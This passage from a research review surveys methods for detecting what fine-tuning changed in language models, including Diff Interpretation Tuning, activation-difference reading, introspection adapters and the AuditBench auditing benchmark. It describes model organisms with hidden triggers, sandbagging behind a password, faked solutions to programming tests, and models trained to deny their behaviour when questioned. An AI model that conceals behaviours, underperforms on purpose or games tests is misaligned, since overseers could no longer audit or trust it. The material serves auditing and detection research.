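2. It adjusts each input little by little, following the gradients of both classifiers, until they give it different labels. A penalty keeps the input close to ten real examples.
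3. It produces a second set in the same way, this time looking for inputs on which the classifiers agree.
4. A language model reads both sets and writes an explanation of when the classifiers agree and when they diverge.

For text, steps 2 and 3 produce lists of numbers, so SLED replaces each list with the nearest sentence from a collection that a language model wrote for the task. According to one explanation, two hate speech detectors disagree on frustration, sarcasm and ironic criticism, and agree on constructive and respectful messages.

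To test an explanation, Malladi and colleagues give it to another language model, which predicts whether the classifiers will agree on a given input. On three text tasks, the predictions were right for 77% of the inputs that SLED had used to write the explanation and for 67% of new, real texts. Agreement and disagreement were equally common among the new texts, so guessing would score 50%. Explanations by a language model that had seen all the classifiers' training data scored 59% and 57% on the same two sets. Ten people with a background in computer science predicted correctly 63.5% of the time from SLED's explanations. The explanations help predict whether the classifiers will agree, but they leave out much of what separates the two.

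In tests on tables of data, leaving out the penalty cut accuracy on new inputs by 19 percentage points, because the search moved to strange inputs that real data never contains. A search for triggers in a chat model would face the same trade-off, since the penalty could also steer it away from a trigger, which may itself be a strange input. SLED would also need changes before it could be applied to chat models. It can compare two classifiers by checking whether their labels match, but two chat models almost always word their replies differently, and most of those differences mean nothing.

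### Asking the fine-tuned model

An investigator can also ask M' directly what has changed. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that this sometimes works, even though the training examples may only display a behaviour and never name it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that a model they had fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure," without having been trained to describe itself.

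*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses open models to repeat Betley and colleagues' three main experiments. One model learned to prefer a gamble to a smaller but certain reward, and another learned to write code with security flaws. The third learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model has to get the other player to say a chosen word without saying it first or revealing its aim. The table shows how often the models correctly described the behaviour they were trained on.

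| Trained behaviour | Typical question | Rank-1 adapter on one matrix | Rank-32 adapter on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take risky gambles | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Write insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 85% | 82% |
| Make the user say "ring" | What word do you want the user to say? | 66% | 72% |
| Make the user say "spring" | The same | 56% | 68% |

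These scores are high for models with no training in self-description, and even the smallest possible adapter was enough. But the comparison is between adapters, so we can't tell from it how often the models would have given the same answers before fine-tuning. The questions also reveal much of the answer. Someone who asks "secure or insecure?" already suspects that the code is the problem, whereas an investigator who knows nothing about M' would have to start with a question like "How have you changed?"

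Bozoukov and colleagues also found the main direction in which each adapter shifts the model's activations. They then removed the adapter and added that direction to the base model's activations instead. The scores barely changed for the gambling model and the two word games, and fell from 85% to 76% for insecure code. A constant shift in one direction is thus enough to make a model both behave differently and describe the new behaviour. The directions for gambling and insecure code had almost nothing in common, so fine-tuning does not seem to switch on a model's general ability to describe its own behaviour.

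Results for ordinary models are much less encouraging. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, for example how often they would give up a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions correlated only 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking it the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched the model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. The models seem able to predict fairly well how AI assistants behave, but not much about how they themselves differ. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

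The two sets of results are compatible because Blandfort and Pawar studied released models and asked how their behavior varies from one situation to the next, while Bozoukov and colleagues trained a single strong trait into each model. Self-report is probably most useful after narrow fine-tuning, and an investigator should also ask M the same question to avoid mistaking a generic answer for a change. Neither self-report nor this comparison helps with a model that has learned not to disclose its behavior, as the models in AuditBench have.

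### Reading the difference in activations

A fine-tuned model may reveal its training on texts that have nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method based on this, the *Activation Difference Lens* (ADL). They run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and record the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. Then they subtract and average:

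δⱼ = average over all texts of (h'ⱼ − hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the activation of M at token j, and h'ⱼ is that of M'. The texts cover many subjects, so changes that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out, leaving the shift that occurs in M' regardless of subject.

The next step is to turn δ into words. The logit lens does this by listing the vocabulary tokens that δ promotes. A second tool, *Patchscope*, worked better. It uses a prompt in which several words each appear twice in a row, and inserts δ at the last position, where the next word to be repeated would go. The model then predicts a word for whatever δ represents.

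The researchers also *steer* M' by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it generates text, using the largest multiple that still produces coherent text. This exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added. They tried it on a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began with "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". The tokens from Patchscope included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

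In the last step, an agent based on GPT-5 receives the tokens and the steered replies and tries to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It can also send a limited number of prompts to both models. (Swadha and colleagues similarly have an agent run an adapter and write out the skill document behind it.) A second model, which is given the right answer, grades the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally means the agent found the broad objective, and 4 or more requires specific details.

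Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for instance about how to bake a cake. Six had been trained on harmful advice, which can make a model misbehave in other areas too (*emergent misalignment*). Six played a guessing game in which they had to keep a word secret. The last was the model that expresses a love of cats.

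| Evidence given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Found the broad objective | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL found the broad objective more than twice as often as the agent without it, and specific details 30 times as often. The second ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent without ADL almost never found the details and the agent with ADL still missed them in 70% of cases. But the agent with ADL did better with no prompts than the other agent did with fifty, so the activation differences clearly contain information that is hard to get from conversation.

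### Why narrow test models are too easy

Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can predict them all a little better by representing the topic of cakes whatever the text. Training doesn't penalize this because it includes no documents on other topics.

They tested this by removing the push. As M' processed a text, they replaced the part of its activations along δ with the corresponding part from M. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse for all three models tested, so the push had been useful there. On ordinary web text, the Qwen and Llama models' predictions improved, as expected if the push was a hindrance outside the fine-tuning data. The result for Gemma on ordinary text was unclear, because replacing its activations along unrelated directions harmed its predictions about as much.

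More varied training data reduces this kind of overfitting. The researchers retrained some of the false-fact models with ordinary web text mixed in. Adding one web text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any test. The models generally still learned the false facts, although less well in some cases, especially in a small Llama model. The traces are also faint or absent after broad training, such as the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

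Researchers test description methods mostly on models made by this kind of narrow fine-tuning. A method's high score on these models may partly reflect a constant shift in activations that a more realistic fine-tune would not produce. The averaging that ADL relies on also limits what it can find. A change that takes effect only after a trigger adds nothing to δ, because the trigger does not occur in the web texts.

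Comparing next-token scores works better than ADL when the fine-tuning data is mixed with web text. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, *Diff Mining* lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. Suppose fine-tuning makes "cake" slightly more likely everywhere, but never likely enough to be the top choice. The replies would look normal, and the change might be too small for steering to reveal, but "cake" would still rise to the top of the count. About 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each are enough. The method found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture tested, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data, and an agent given the tokens also earned higher grades.

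A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 odd beliefs about what *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training, prefer. It had also learned to hide these beliefs. *Diff Mining* reports tokens related to at least a third of them. For example, "Chocolate" matches the belief that reward models like recipes with chocolate, even where it does not belong. Some matches are looser, such as "Tech" for a belief about discussions of technology, and with 52 beliefs to choose from, a few matches would probably occur by chance. The tokens also give only the subject of a belief, so an investigator who sees "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, would still have to find out what the model does with either.

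The results again depended on the texts. Words for colours appeared only when the texts included Spanish, because the belief was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. *Diff Mining* can also group tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on both cake baking and comments in computer code, this gave one group for each topic and another made up almost entirely of word fragments in capitals from the headings of the training documents.

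### Listing the features that changed

ADL reduces the whole change to one average per position, while a *crosscoder* is meant to separate the change into parts. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder, like the one Ward and colleagues used to separate mixed meanings, but it is trained on the activations of both models. Each feature has one direction for M and another for M'. If the direction for M is close to zero and the one for M' is not, the feature appears to be new. A person or a language model then names the feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

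Features listed as new are not always new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, reports that the way a crosscoder learns can produce false ones, and that better designs have not fully solved the problem. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a concept, so the concept may appear on the list of additions even though M already had it. The review advises treating these features as hypotheses to test further.

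*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, where the differences are small and an ordinary crosscoder can miss them. A tool tuned to find small differences might also report some that don't exist, so its developers ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It found no features that stood out as belonging to only one copy. The same test could be used on any method that describes differences. It is easy to run, and the correct answer is known because identical copies have no differences.

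### Training a model to put activations into words

The logit lens and Patchscope produce single tokens, and a crosscoder produces a list that someone has to label. Other researchers have trained language models to describe activations in full sentences. In LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a model on activations paired with questions and answers about them. Karvonen and colleagues trained their *activation oracles* on a wider range of tasks, so that they can answer questions that were not in their training data. To study a fine-tune, an investigator gives such a model the difference between the activations of M' and M and asks what the difference means.

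*Natural language autoencoders* are trained without labelled answers. One model turns an activation into a short text, and another rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Both models receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, so the text has to contain the information the second model needs. These autoencoders learn from single activations of one model, and it was not clear whether they could handle differences between two models.

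Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues first tested natural language autoencoders on word arithmetic in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They took the activation for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and checked whether the autoencoder's description of the result mentioned "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations, the descriptions named the right word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

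Blasi Núñez and colleagues then described the differences between four chat models and fine-tuned versions that had to keep a word secret, with 20 secret words for each model. For most of the words, the description included the secret. The best positions came before the user's message, in the fixed text that opens every conversation, so M' did not have to write anything and no clever prompt was needed. They also counted how often each secret word appeared in the descriptions of the other models. Most were rare there, but "book" and, to some extent, "song" were common throughout, so finding "book" in the description of the model that was hiding it is little evidence that the description revealed the secret.

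A broader behaviour was harder to identify. For three Qwen models trained on harmful advice, an agent received the output of one method at a time, and a grader again scored its conclusions from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.55 with ADL, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 2.67 with the autoencoder. An agent that had only the models and five prompts averaged 1.80. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to open with the genre of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned financial advice only in passing. The agent treated the recurring genre descriptions as the finding. The test covered only three models, all narrowly fine-tuned, so the ranking could easily change for other fine-tunes.

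Reusing a trained describer also has limits. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B worked about as well on lightly fine-tuned versions as on the original, but failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, most of them code. A fluent description of an activation may also reflect what the describer learned in training more than the activation itself. Researchers still disagree about whether this happens.

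## How can a model be trained to describe its own change?

A fine-tuned model can sometimes describe what it has learned, but without training in self-description its answers are unreliable. Goel and colleagues' method, *Diff Interpretation Tuning* (DIT), provides that training through an extra LoRA adapter. Goel's MIT thesis, *Learning to Interpret Language Model Diffs* (September 2025), described an early version. The full paper followed in October and was accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

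### Attaching the diff instead of encoding it

Solving WeightDiffQA requires choosing a type of model and a way to input the millions of numbers in a diff. Goel and colleagues use the base model M and input the diff by adding it to M's weights. They reason that M can already use a diff in this form, since adding one changes what M writes. M only needs to learn to answer questions about the diff, which it does through a second adapter, the *DIT adapter*.

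With both attached, a layer computes

(W + ΔW + C)x = Wx + ΔWx + Cx

where C is the DIT adapter's change to the same matrix. The order of addition doesn't matter, so there are two equally good ways to view the method. The DIT adapter can be an attachment that lets M' describe itself, or M and the DIT adapter together can be a fixed reader into which an investigator plugs one diff after another. The second view makes DIT look much like training a separate reader, except that here the diff runs as part of the reader.

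### The training procedure

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Make a fine-tuned model M₁ with a known answer, as in the earlier Harry Potter example. The question q could be "What topic have you been trained on?" and the correct answer y "Harry Potter".
2. Repeat with other answers until there are thousands of models M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ.
3. Train one adapter A so that every Mᵢ gives its own correct answer when A is attached.

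The last step minimizes the loss

L(A) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Mᵢ ⊕ A, qᵢ, yᵢ)

where ⊕ means "with the adapter attached". The term ℓ measures how unlikely the model finds the correct answer:

ℓ(model, q, y) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the tth token of the answer, and P is the probability the model assigns to it given the question and the earlier tokens. Suppose the answer is "Harry Potter", and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Harry" and then 0.8 to "Potter". The loss is −log(0.5) − log(0.8), or about 0.92. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.12. The sum over i averages this loss over all the fine-tuned models. Training changes only the numbers in A.

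The question is the same throughout each experiment, so its wording gives no clue to the answer. With 4,660 models that each have a different topic, if A ignored the diffs, it could do no better than spread its probability evenly over the topics, which gives an average loss of about 8.4. To get well below that, A has to make the answer depend on the diff. A could still learn to recognize the diffs it trained on, so it has to be tested on new ones.

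### From a headline to an answer

In one test case from the news experiment, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the headline "A championship dragon boat race thrilled crowds during Vancouver's multicultural summer celebration." It then wrote 100 short news stories about the event in the voices of various characters, such as a sceptical thinker. It had to cover only a couple of words of the headline per sentence, put filler in between, and never write a sentence that looked like the headline. Goel and colleagues then fine-tuned M to produce these stories in response to the prompt "Please generate a short news story," which produced a rank-8 diff.

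They had already trained a DIT adapter on 8,760 other diffs made the same way. They attached it to the dragon boat model and asked, "What news headline have you been trained on?" The version built on Gemma3-4B answered that Vancouver's annual dragon boat race "drew over 10,000 spectators" for a multicultural championship. The model had never seen the headline, so it had to infer the answer from the stories it was trained on.

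OpenAI's o4-mini graded the answer's similarity to the headline on a scale from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical) and gave it a 5. The attendance figure in the answer isn't in the headline. It may come from the invented stories, or the model may have made it up, but the grade doesn't depend on where it came from.

Less accurate answers can sound just as plausible. One headline reported that officials had taken money from library renovations to repair roads, and the model answered that the road repairs were delayed (scored 3). Another reported that a coalition had got armed officers removed from schools, and the model answered that the coalition had got rid of school uniforms (scored 2). An investigator who didn't know the headlines could not tell from the wording which answers to trust. Goel and colleagues list as a weakness that DIT's answers come with no certificate of correctness.

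The experiment used 8,860 diffs in all, with 100 held out for testing. These are the average grades:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask M' for the headline once | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ask M' 20 questions about its training data | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Have M' write a news story, then summarize it | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| DIT | 4.22 | 4.56 |

DIT did best on both models, but its lead over asking for a story and summarizing it is smaller than the averages suggest. On Gemma, 91% of DIT's answers and 90% of the story summaries earned at least a 4, which means they had the main idea right. DIT's answers were more precise, with 66% earning a 5, compared with 25% of the summaries. Goel and colleagues explain that a generated story contains details that are not in the headline, and that o4-mini sometimes includes them in its summary. The test therefore shows that DIT can condense scattered information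 into an accurate sentence. It is weaker evidence that DIT can find hidden information, because these models write about the event whenever someone gives them the prompt from training.

### Topics hidden behind a code

The other experiment does hide the information. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 diffs, each with its own topic, such as Lady Gaga, Pac-Man or Ricardian equivalence, a theory in economics. They generated the training data for each topic by having GPT-4o mini answer 270 questions as "a big fan" of it, mentioning the topic wherever possible.

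Each model also got a random three-digit code, like the 432 that makes the NBA model talk about basketball. Fine-tuning used prompts with the right code, with a wrong code and with no code. After the right code, the model learned to give the fan's answer. In the other two cases, training penalized any departure from the base model, using the *KL divergence* between their next-token probabilities. This measure is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The combined loss was

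L = (L_right + L_wrong + 5 × L_none) / 7

The weight of 5 puts most of the pressure on behaving normally when there is no code.

The researchers trained the DIT adapter on 4,660 of these diffs and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were not among the training answers. They asked "What topic were you trained on?" without the code. For comparison, they asked M' the same question without the DIT adapter, and also asked it 20 everyday questions to see whether its replies would reveal the topic. In both cases o4-mini read the replies and guessed the topic. The table gives the average similarity between the guess and the true topic, again on a scale from 1 to 5.

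| Base model | One direct question | 20 questions | One direct question, with the code | 20 questions, with the code | DIT, without the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 2.79 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 3.28 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 3.12 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 3.40 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.09 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

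The two columns with the code serve as a check that the models learned the behaviour and as an estimate of how much someone who knew the trigger could find out. They are not realistic ways to investigate a model, because an investigator would not normally know the trigger. DIT without the code did about as well as 20 questions with it on the three larger models, and somewhat worse on the two smallest. With Gemma3-1B, 16% of DIT's answers earned the lowest grade, compared with none for Gemma3-4B.

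The 20 questions may even make the method that uses them look better than it is, since they came from the same pool as the questions used in fine-tuning. An agent based on GPT-5.1, which wrote its own questions and could ask both M and M' up to 20 of them, did worse. Raising the limit to 100 questions on Qwen3-4B hardly helped.

The grader sometimes gave vague guesses high scores, such as a 4 for "science" when the topic was "Unfalsifiable Claim" and for "statistics" when it was "Confusion of Correlation and Causation". This can't account for the main result, because 87% of DIT's answers on Qwen3-4B scored a 5. The researchers also scored each guess by comparing its *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, with that of the true topic. This ranked the methods in much the same order. The individual scores were not always better than the grader's, because this measure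 tends to give higher scores to texts that share words. It rated "Halo" a fairly good match for "Halo Effect in Marketing", a guess the grader had given a 1.

### How many fine-tuned models it takes

Training requires thousands of labelled models, but small diffs are cheap to make. Goel and colleagues trained many at once by keeping one copy of M in memory and sending each text in a batch through its own small adapter. One hidden-topic diff for Qwen3-4B took 29 seconds on an H100, a data centre chip that rented for about $2 an hour, so the full set of 4,760 cost around $77. A news diff for the same model took under four seconds. These figures exclude the cost of writing the training texts, which was about $120 for the news stories.

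Fewer diffs would have been enough for a useful adapter. On Qwen3-4B, the average grade for hidden topics rose as follows:

| Diffs used to train the DIT adapter | Average grade |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.19 |
| 36 | 2.32 |
| 145 | 3.78 |
| 291 | 4.17 |
| 1,165 | 4.73 |
| 4,660 | 4.78 |

Most of the gain came from the first few hundred training diffs, at least when the test diffs were of the same kind. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) released the diffs and adapters from *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, so other researchers can repeat these tests without making their own.

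### New triggers and larger diffs

The trigger in every training diff was a code of the same form, so the DIT adapter might have learned a method that works only for codes. To check, Goel and colleagues made new test models whose trigger was a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen. The average grade on Qwen3-4B was 4.66 when the space came at the start of the message and 4.58 when it could be anywhere, compared with 4.76 for the codes. Asking the test models 20 ordinary questions instead scored 1.69 and 2.31, respectively, for the two placements of the space.

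The adapter thus does not depend on the format of the code. It also does not reveal the trigger, even if the researchers train it to do so. In the forum discussion of the paper, one commenter worried that naming the behaviour would be much harder if any word could be the trigger. Goel and colleagues replied that covering more varied triggers would probably take more varied training data, and that they did not know how to cover rare ones.

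The DIT adapter was trained on rank-1 diffs but also worked on diffs of higher rank. For ranks from 1 to 64, average grades were between 4.54 and 4.79 on Qwen3-4B and between 4.80 and 4.88 on Gemma3-4B, with no decline as the rank increased. For full-parameter fine-tuning, the average grade was still 4.58 on Gemma but dropped to 2.75 on Qwen, where 31% of the answers received a 5 and 43% received a 1.

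The fully fine-tuned Qwen models had learned their topics, since 20 questions with the code still scored 4.53. But when asked directly, again with the code, what topic they were trained on, they scored only 1.88, compared with at least 3.28 for the LoRA versions. The topic seems to have had less influence on their answers to that question, which may explain part of DIT's drop, since DIT asks the same question. Increasing the DIT adapter's rank from 1 to 16 raised grades on full-parameter diffs only slightly, and they levelled off after that.

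These tests show that a reader trained on the smallest adapters can work on changes to every weight. It may not work on an ordinary full-parameter fine-tune, though, because each full diff in the tests came from 270 questions about a single topic, and an ordinary fine-tune could involve many behaviours and far more data.

### An adapter for one task fails on the other

The two experiments produced one DIT adapter for topics and one for headlines. Goel and colleagues tested each adapter on the models used to test the other. They prompted each adapter with the question it was trained on, then had o4-mini convert the answer to the required form. For example, the topic adapter could answer "dragon boats", and o4-mini would turn that into a headline.

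| | Hidden topics, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics, Gemma3-4B | News, Qwen3-4B | News, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic adapter | 4.76 | 4.82 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| News adapter | 1.22 | 1.16 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| No DIT adapter, one direct question | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Outside its own task, neither adapter did much better than no adapter. On Gemma, 94% of the headlines that the topic adapter produced from news diffs had nothing in common with the true ones. This is a severe limit, because someone investigating an unknown model doesn't know what kind of fine-tuning it had and so can't pick the matching adapter. It also makes the high grades harder to interpret, since the adapters can evidently extract information from new diffs only if those diffs were made by nearly the same recipe as their training diffs.

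Goel and colleagues blame the training data, which was small and had only one type of behaviour and one question per adapter. They expect more varied diffs and questions to help. They also suggest letting the model reason at length before it answers. This would probably require reinforcement learning, which rewards good results without showing the model how to reach them.

They also point to a flaw in the design. The model is asked how M' differs from M, but it has no access to the unmodified M when it answers. Every layer runs with W, ΔW and C added together, so the model cannot run the same text without ΔW and compare. Anything it needs to know about M's normal behaviour has to be stored in the DIT adapter during training.

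The DIT adapter may also alter the effect of the diff it is supposed to describe. Its contribution Cx changes the activations that reach later layers, and the diff's effect there depends on those activations. In the two-by-two example from earlier, the diff adds 5 × x₁ × (0.6, 0.8) to the output. If the DIT adapter pushed x₁ to zero in an earlier layer, this part of the diff would have no effect, leaving nothing to describe. The researchers would prefer a design in which the model can access its internals both with and without the diff.

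No experiment in the paper separates the effect of the data from that of the design. But Shenoy and colleagues later kept the design and got much broader generalization, mostly by using larger models, so the design's flaw can't fully explain the paper's narrower generalization.

### What the DIT adapter might be doing

It is still unknown how the adapter gets from a diff to an answer. The commenter in the forum guessed that it somehow imitates the trigger and then makes the model name whatever topic this brings up, instead of just talking about it. Goel and colleagues replied that they had a fairly similar idea, that the adapter draws out the concept and then puts it in the right form. If so, the answer comes mostly from the diff, which brings up the topic as it would after the trigger. The adapter sets this off rather than really translating weights into words.

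This account would fit the failure across tasks, since bringing up a hidden topic and summarizing a news event may call for different prompting. It also fits the finding that, on rank-1 diffs, a rank-1 DIT adapter did about as well as larger ones. Neither result is strong evidence for the account. The researchers also plotted the size of the changes in each layer and found that the pattern varied across diffs, so the adapter is probably not relying on one fixed location. They leave open whether DIT teaches a model to interpret the weights themselves or the activations that the changed weights produce.

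The commenter suggested replacing the adapter with a fixed addition to the activations, which would be easier to inspect, and checking whether that addition resembles the model's representation of a trigger. Goel and colleagues thought this was worth trying, but an earlier attempt to put a diff into a simpler form had failed. That attempt used a *soft prompt*. A model normally converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. In a soft prompt, training sets these numbers directly, so they don't have to correspond to real words.

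The researchers trained a soft prompt to make M behave like M', using the prompt in place of the weight diff. With the prompt, M behaved very similarly to M'. But when they tried to interpret the prompt, it resembled neither the trigger nor the behaviour they had trained into M'. A soft prompt usually contains far fewer numbers than a weight diff, so reducing the amount to read is evidently not enough to make the change interpretable. The soft prompt's training did not reward readability, whereas the loss for a DIT adapter falls only when the model puts the correct answer into words.

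## Does trained self-description work on unfamiliar fine-tunes?

Each Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) adapter works on only one kind of fine-tune, so Shenoy and colleagues tried to train one that works on many. Their *introspection adapter*, published in April 2026, keeps DIT's design, with three changes. The main base model is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, about nine times the size of the largest model in Goel and colleagues' experiments. The training models cover eight families of behaviour instead of one. A second stage of training favours accurate reports over invented ones.

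### Eight families of behaviour

| Family | Models | What one of them learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mention tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Add invented times to a few of its replies |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduce errors, but only when asked to fix spelling |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always choose the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Play down fire risks |
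| Benign roleplay | 100 | Act as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourage unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as a distraction |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answer mathematics questions correctly only with a password |

*Sandbagging* is deliberately performing below one's ability.

The researchers rewrote the training replies in the heuristic family to remove any mention of the rule behind them but keep the choice it led to. Otherwise, the adapter might have learned to repeat the stated rule without working anything out. In the rare-quirk family, only 6% to 15% of each model's 10,000 training replies show the quirk. For some of the obscured models, a quarter of the training examples showed the harmful behaviour, and at least as many showed one or two harmless quirks.

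The questions vary too, whereas each DIT adapter learned to answer only one question. A typical question is "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" The correct answer is a first-person sentence about the behaviour. In the first stage, the adapter trains on these question-answer pairs, using the same loss as DIT.

### Choosing between two reports

The first stage trains the adapter only on correct answers. The second stage, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains it on pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. To build these pairs, Shenoy and colleagues leave 10% of the behaviours out of the first stage. They then attach the adapter to the models with those behaviours, collect its reports, and have a language model score each report from 1 to 10 against the true description. In every pair, the preferred report must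 score at least 7, and the rejected one must score at least two points lower.

Suppose a model has learned to label each sentence with a warning about hazards and the protective gear they call for. The candidates might be the following, with scores taken from the scoring instructions:

| Report | Score |
|---|---|
| The true description | 10 |
| It includes a precaution about protective gear | 8 |
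| It wears steel-toed boots when the subject is construction | 6 |
| A description of some unrelated behaviour | 1 |

The second and third reports make a valid pair, because the second scores 8, which is high enough for the preferred report, and the third scores two points lower. The third and fourth don't make a valid pair, because the third's score of 6 is too low for the preferred report. The researchers add the true description and the unrelated ones to the pool, so there are usable pairs even if all the adapter's own reports are poor.

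If y⁺ is the preferred report and y⁻ the rejected one, the standard DPO loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻))])

Here P is the probability the model now gives a report, and P₀ is the probability it gave the same report before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in P/P₀. At the start, P equals P₀ for both reports, so the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better report and halves that of the worse one, then with β = 1 the loss falls to −log(0.8), or about 0.22.

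Adding the DPO stage raised the share of correct reports on every group of test models, most of all on AuditBench and the obscured harmful behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues think it works by suppressing invented reports. That is plausible, but they measured the *verbalization rate*, the share of answers that correctly describe a behaviour the model has. They note that this rate counts only true positives. It therefore can't show whether DPO reduces false reports on a model with nothing to report.

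### How AuditBench works

The main test of the adapter is *AuditBench*, which several of the same researchers had built. For this benchmark, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every reply, but others appear only in certain contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, another leans towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases.

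The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways. *Transcript distillation* trains the model on 3,000 conversations that display the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 displayed the behaviour, so the training data contains descriptions of the behaviour rather than examples of it.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. They used an automated questioner to elicit confessions and a language model to rewrite the replies so that they no longer revealed the behaviour. They trained half the models to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained the other half with KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. With 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of hiding them, this produced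 56 models. KTO reduced the confession rate from about 51% to 2% for the models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% for those trained on conversations.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then examines each model. The agent can always set the system prompt and converse with the model, and it usually gets one extra tool. *Black-box* tools use only the model's input and output text. For example, the agent can write the first words of the model's reply, or have the model write the user's next message. *White-box* tools, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, need access to the model's activations. Some black-box tools also come in a *scaffolded* version, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once. The agent ends each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeds if at least one is right. Each score averages 16 runs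 per model.

### The adapter's results on AuditBench

An agent that could question the models with the introspection adapter attached succeeded in 59% of runs. The success rate was 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the activation oracle, the best white-box tool. This is a strong result because the adapter was not trained to handle models that resist confessing.

Its lead over the black-box tools may be smaller than these figures suggest. In a later version of the *AuditBench* paper, scaffolded text completion, which has the model continue raw text outside any conversation, scored 58.0%, while the agent with no extra tool scored 35.5%. *LoRAcles* has since reported the best results on AuditBench, although small differences between scores from separate papers mean little.

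The difficulty also varies between models, which an overall average obscures. Across the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, success averaged 51.3% on models that learned their behavior from documents and were trained to conceal it by a method other than KTO. It averaged 22.2% on models that learned their behavior from conversations and were trained with KTO to conceal it. In that second group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer can't know which group a real model with hidden behavior would resemble.

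Answering in sentences could be one advantage of the adapter. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent often fails to use good evidence. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the agent had sparse autoencoder features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but it asked generic questions about puzzles. Sentences don't always solve this. For a model that becomes peppier as a conversation goes on, the agent had summaries that described this directly, yet it mistook the behaviour for sycophancy.

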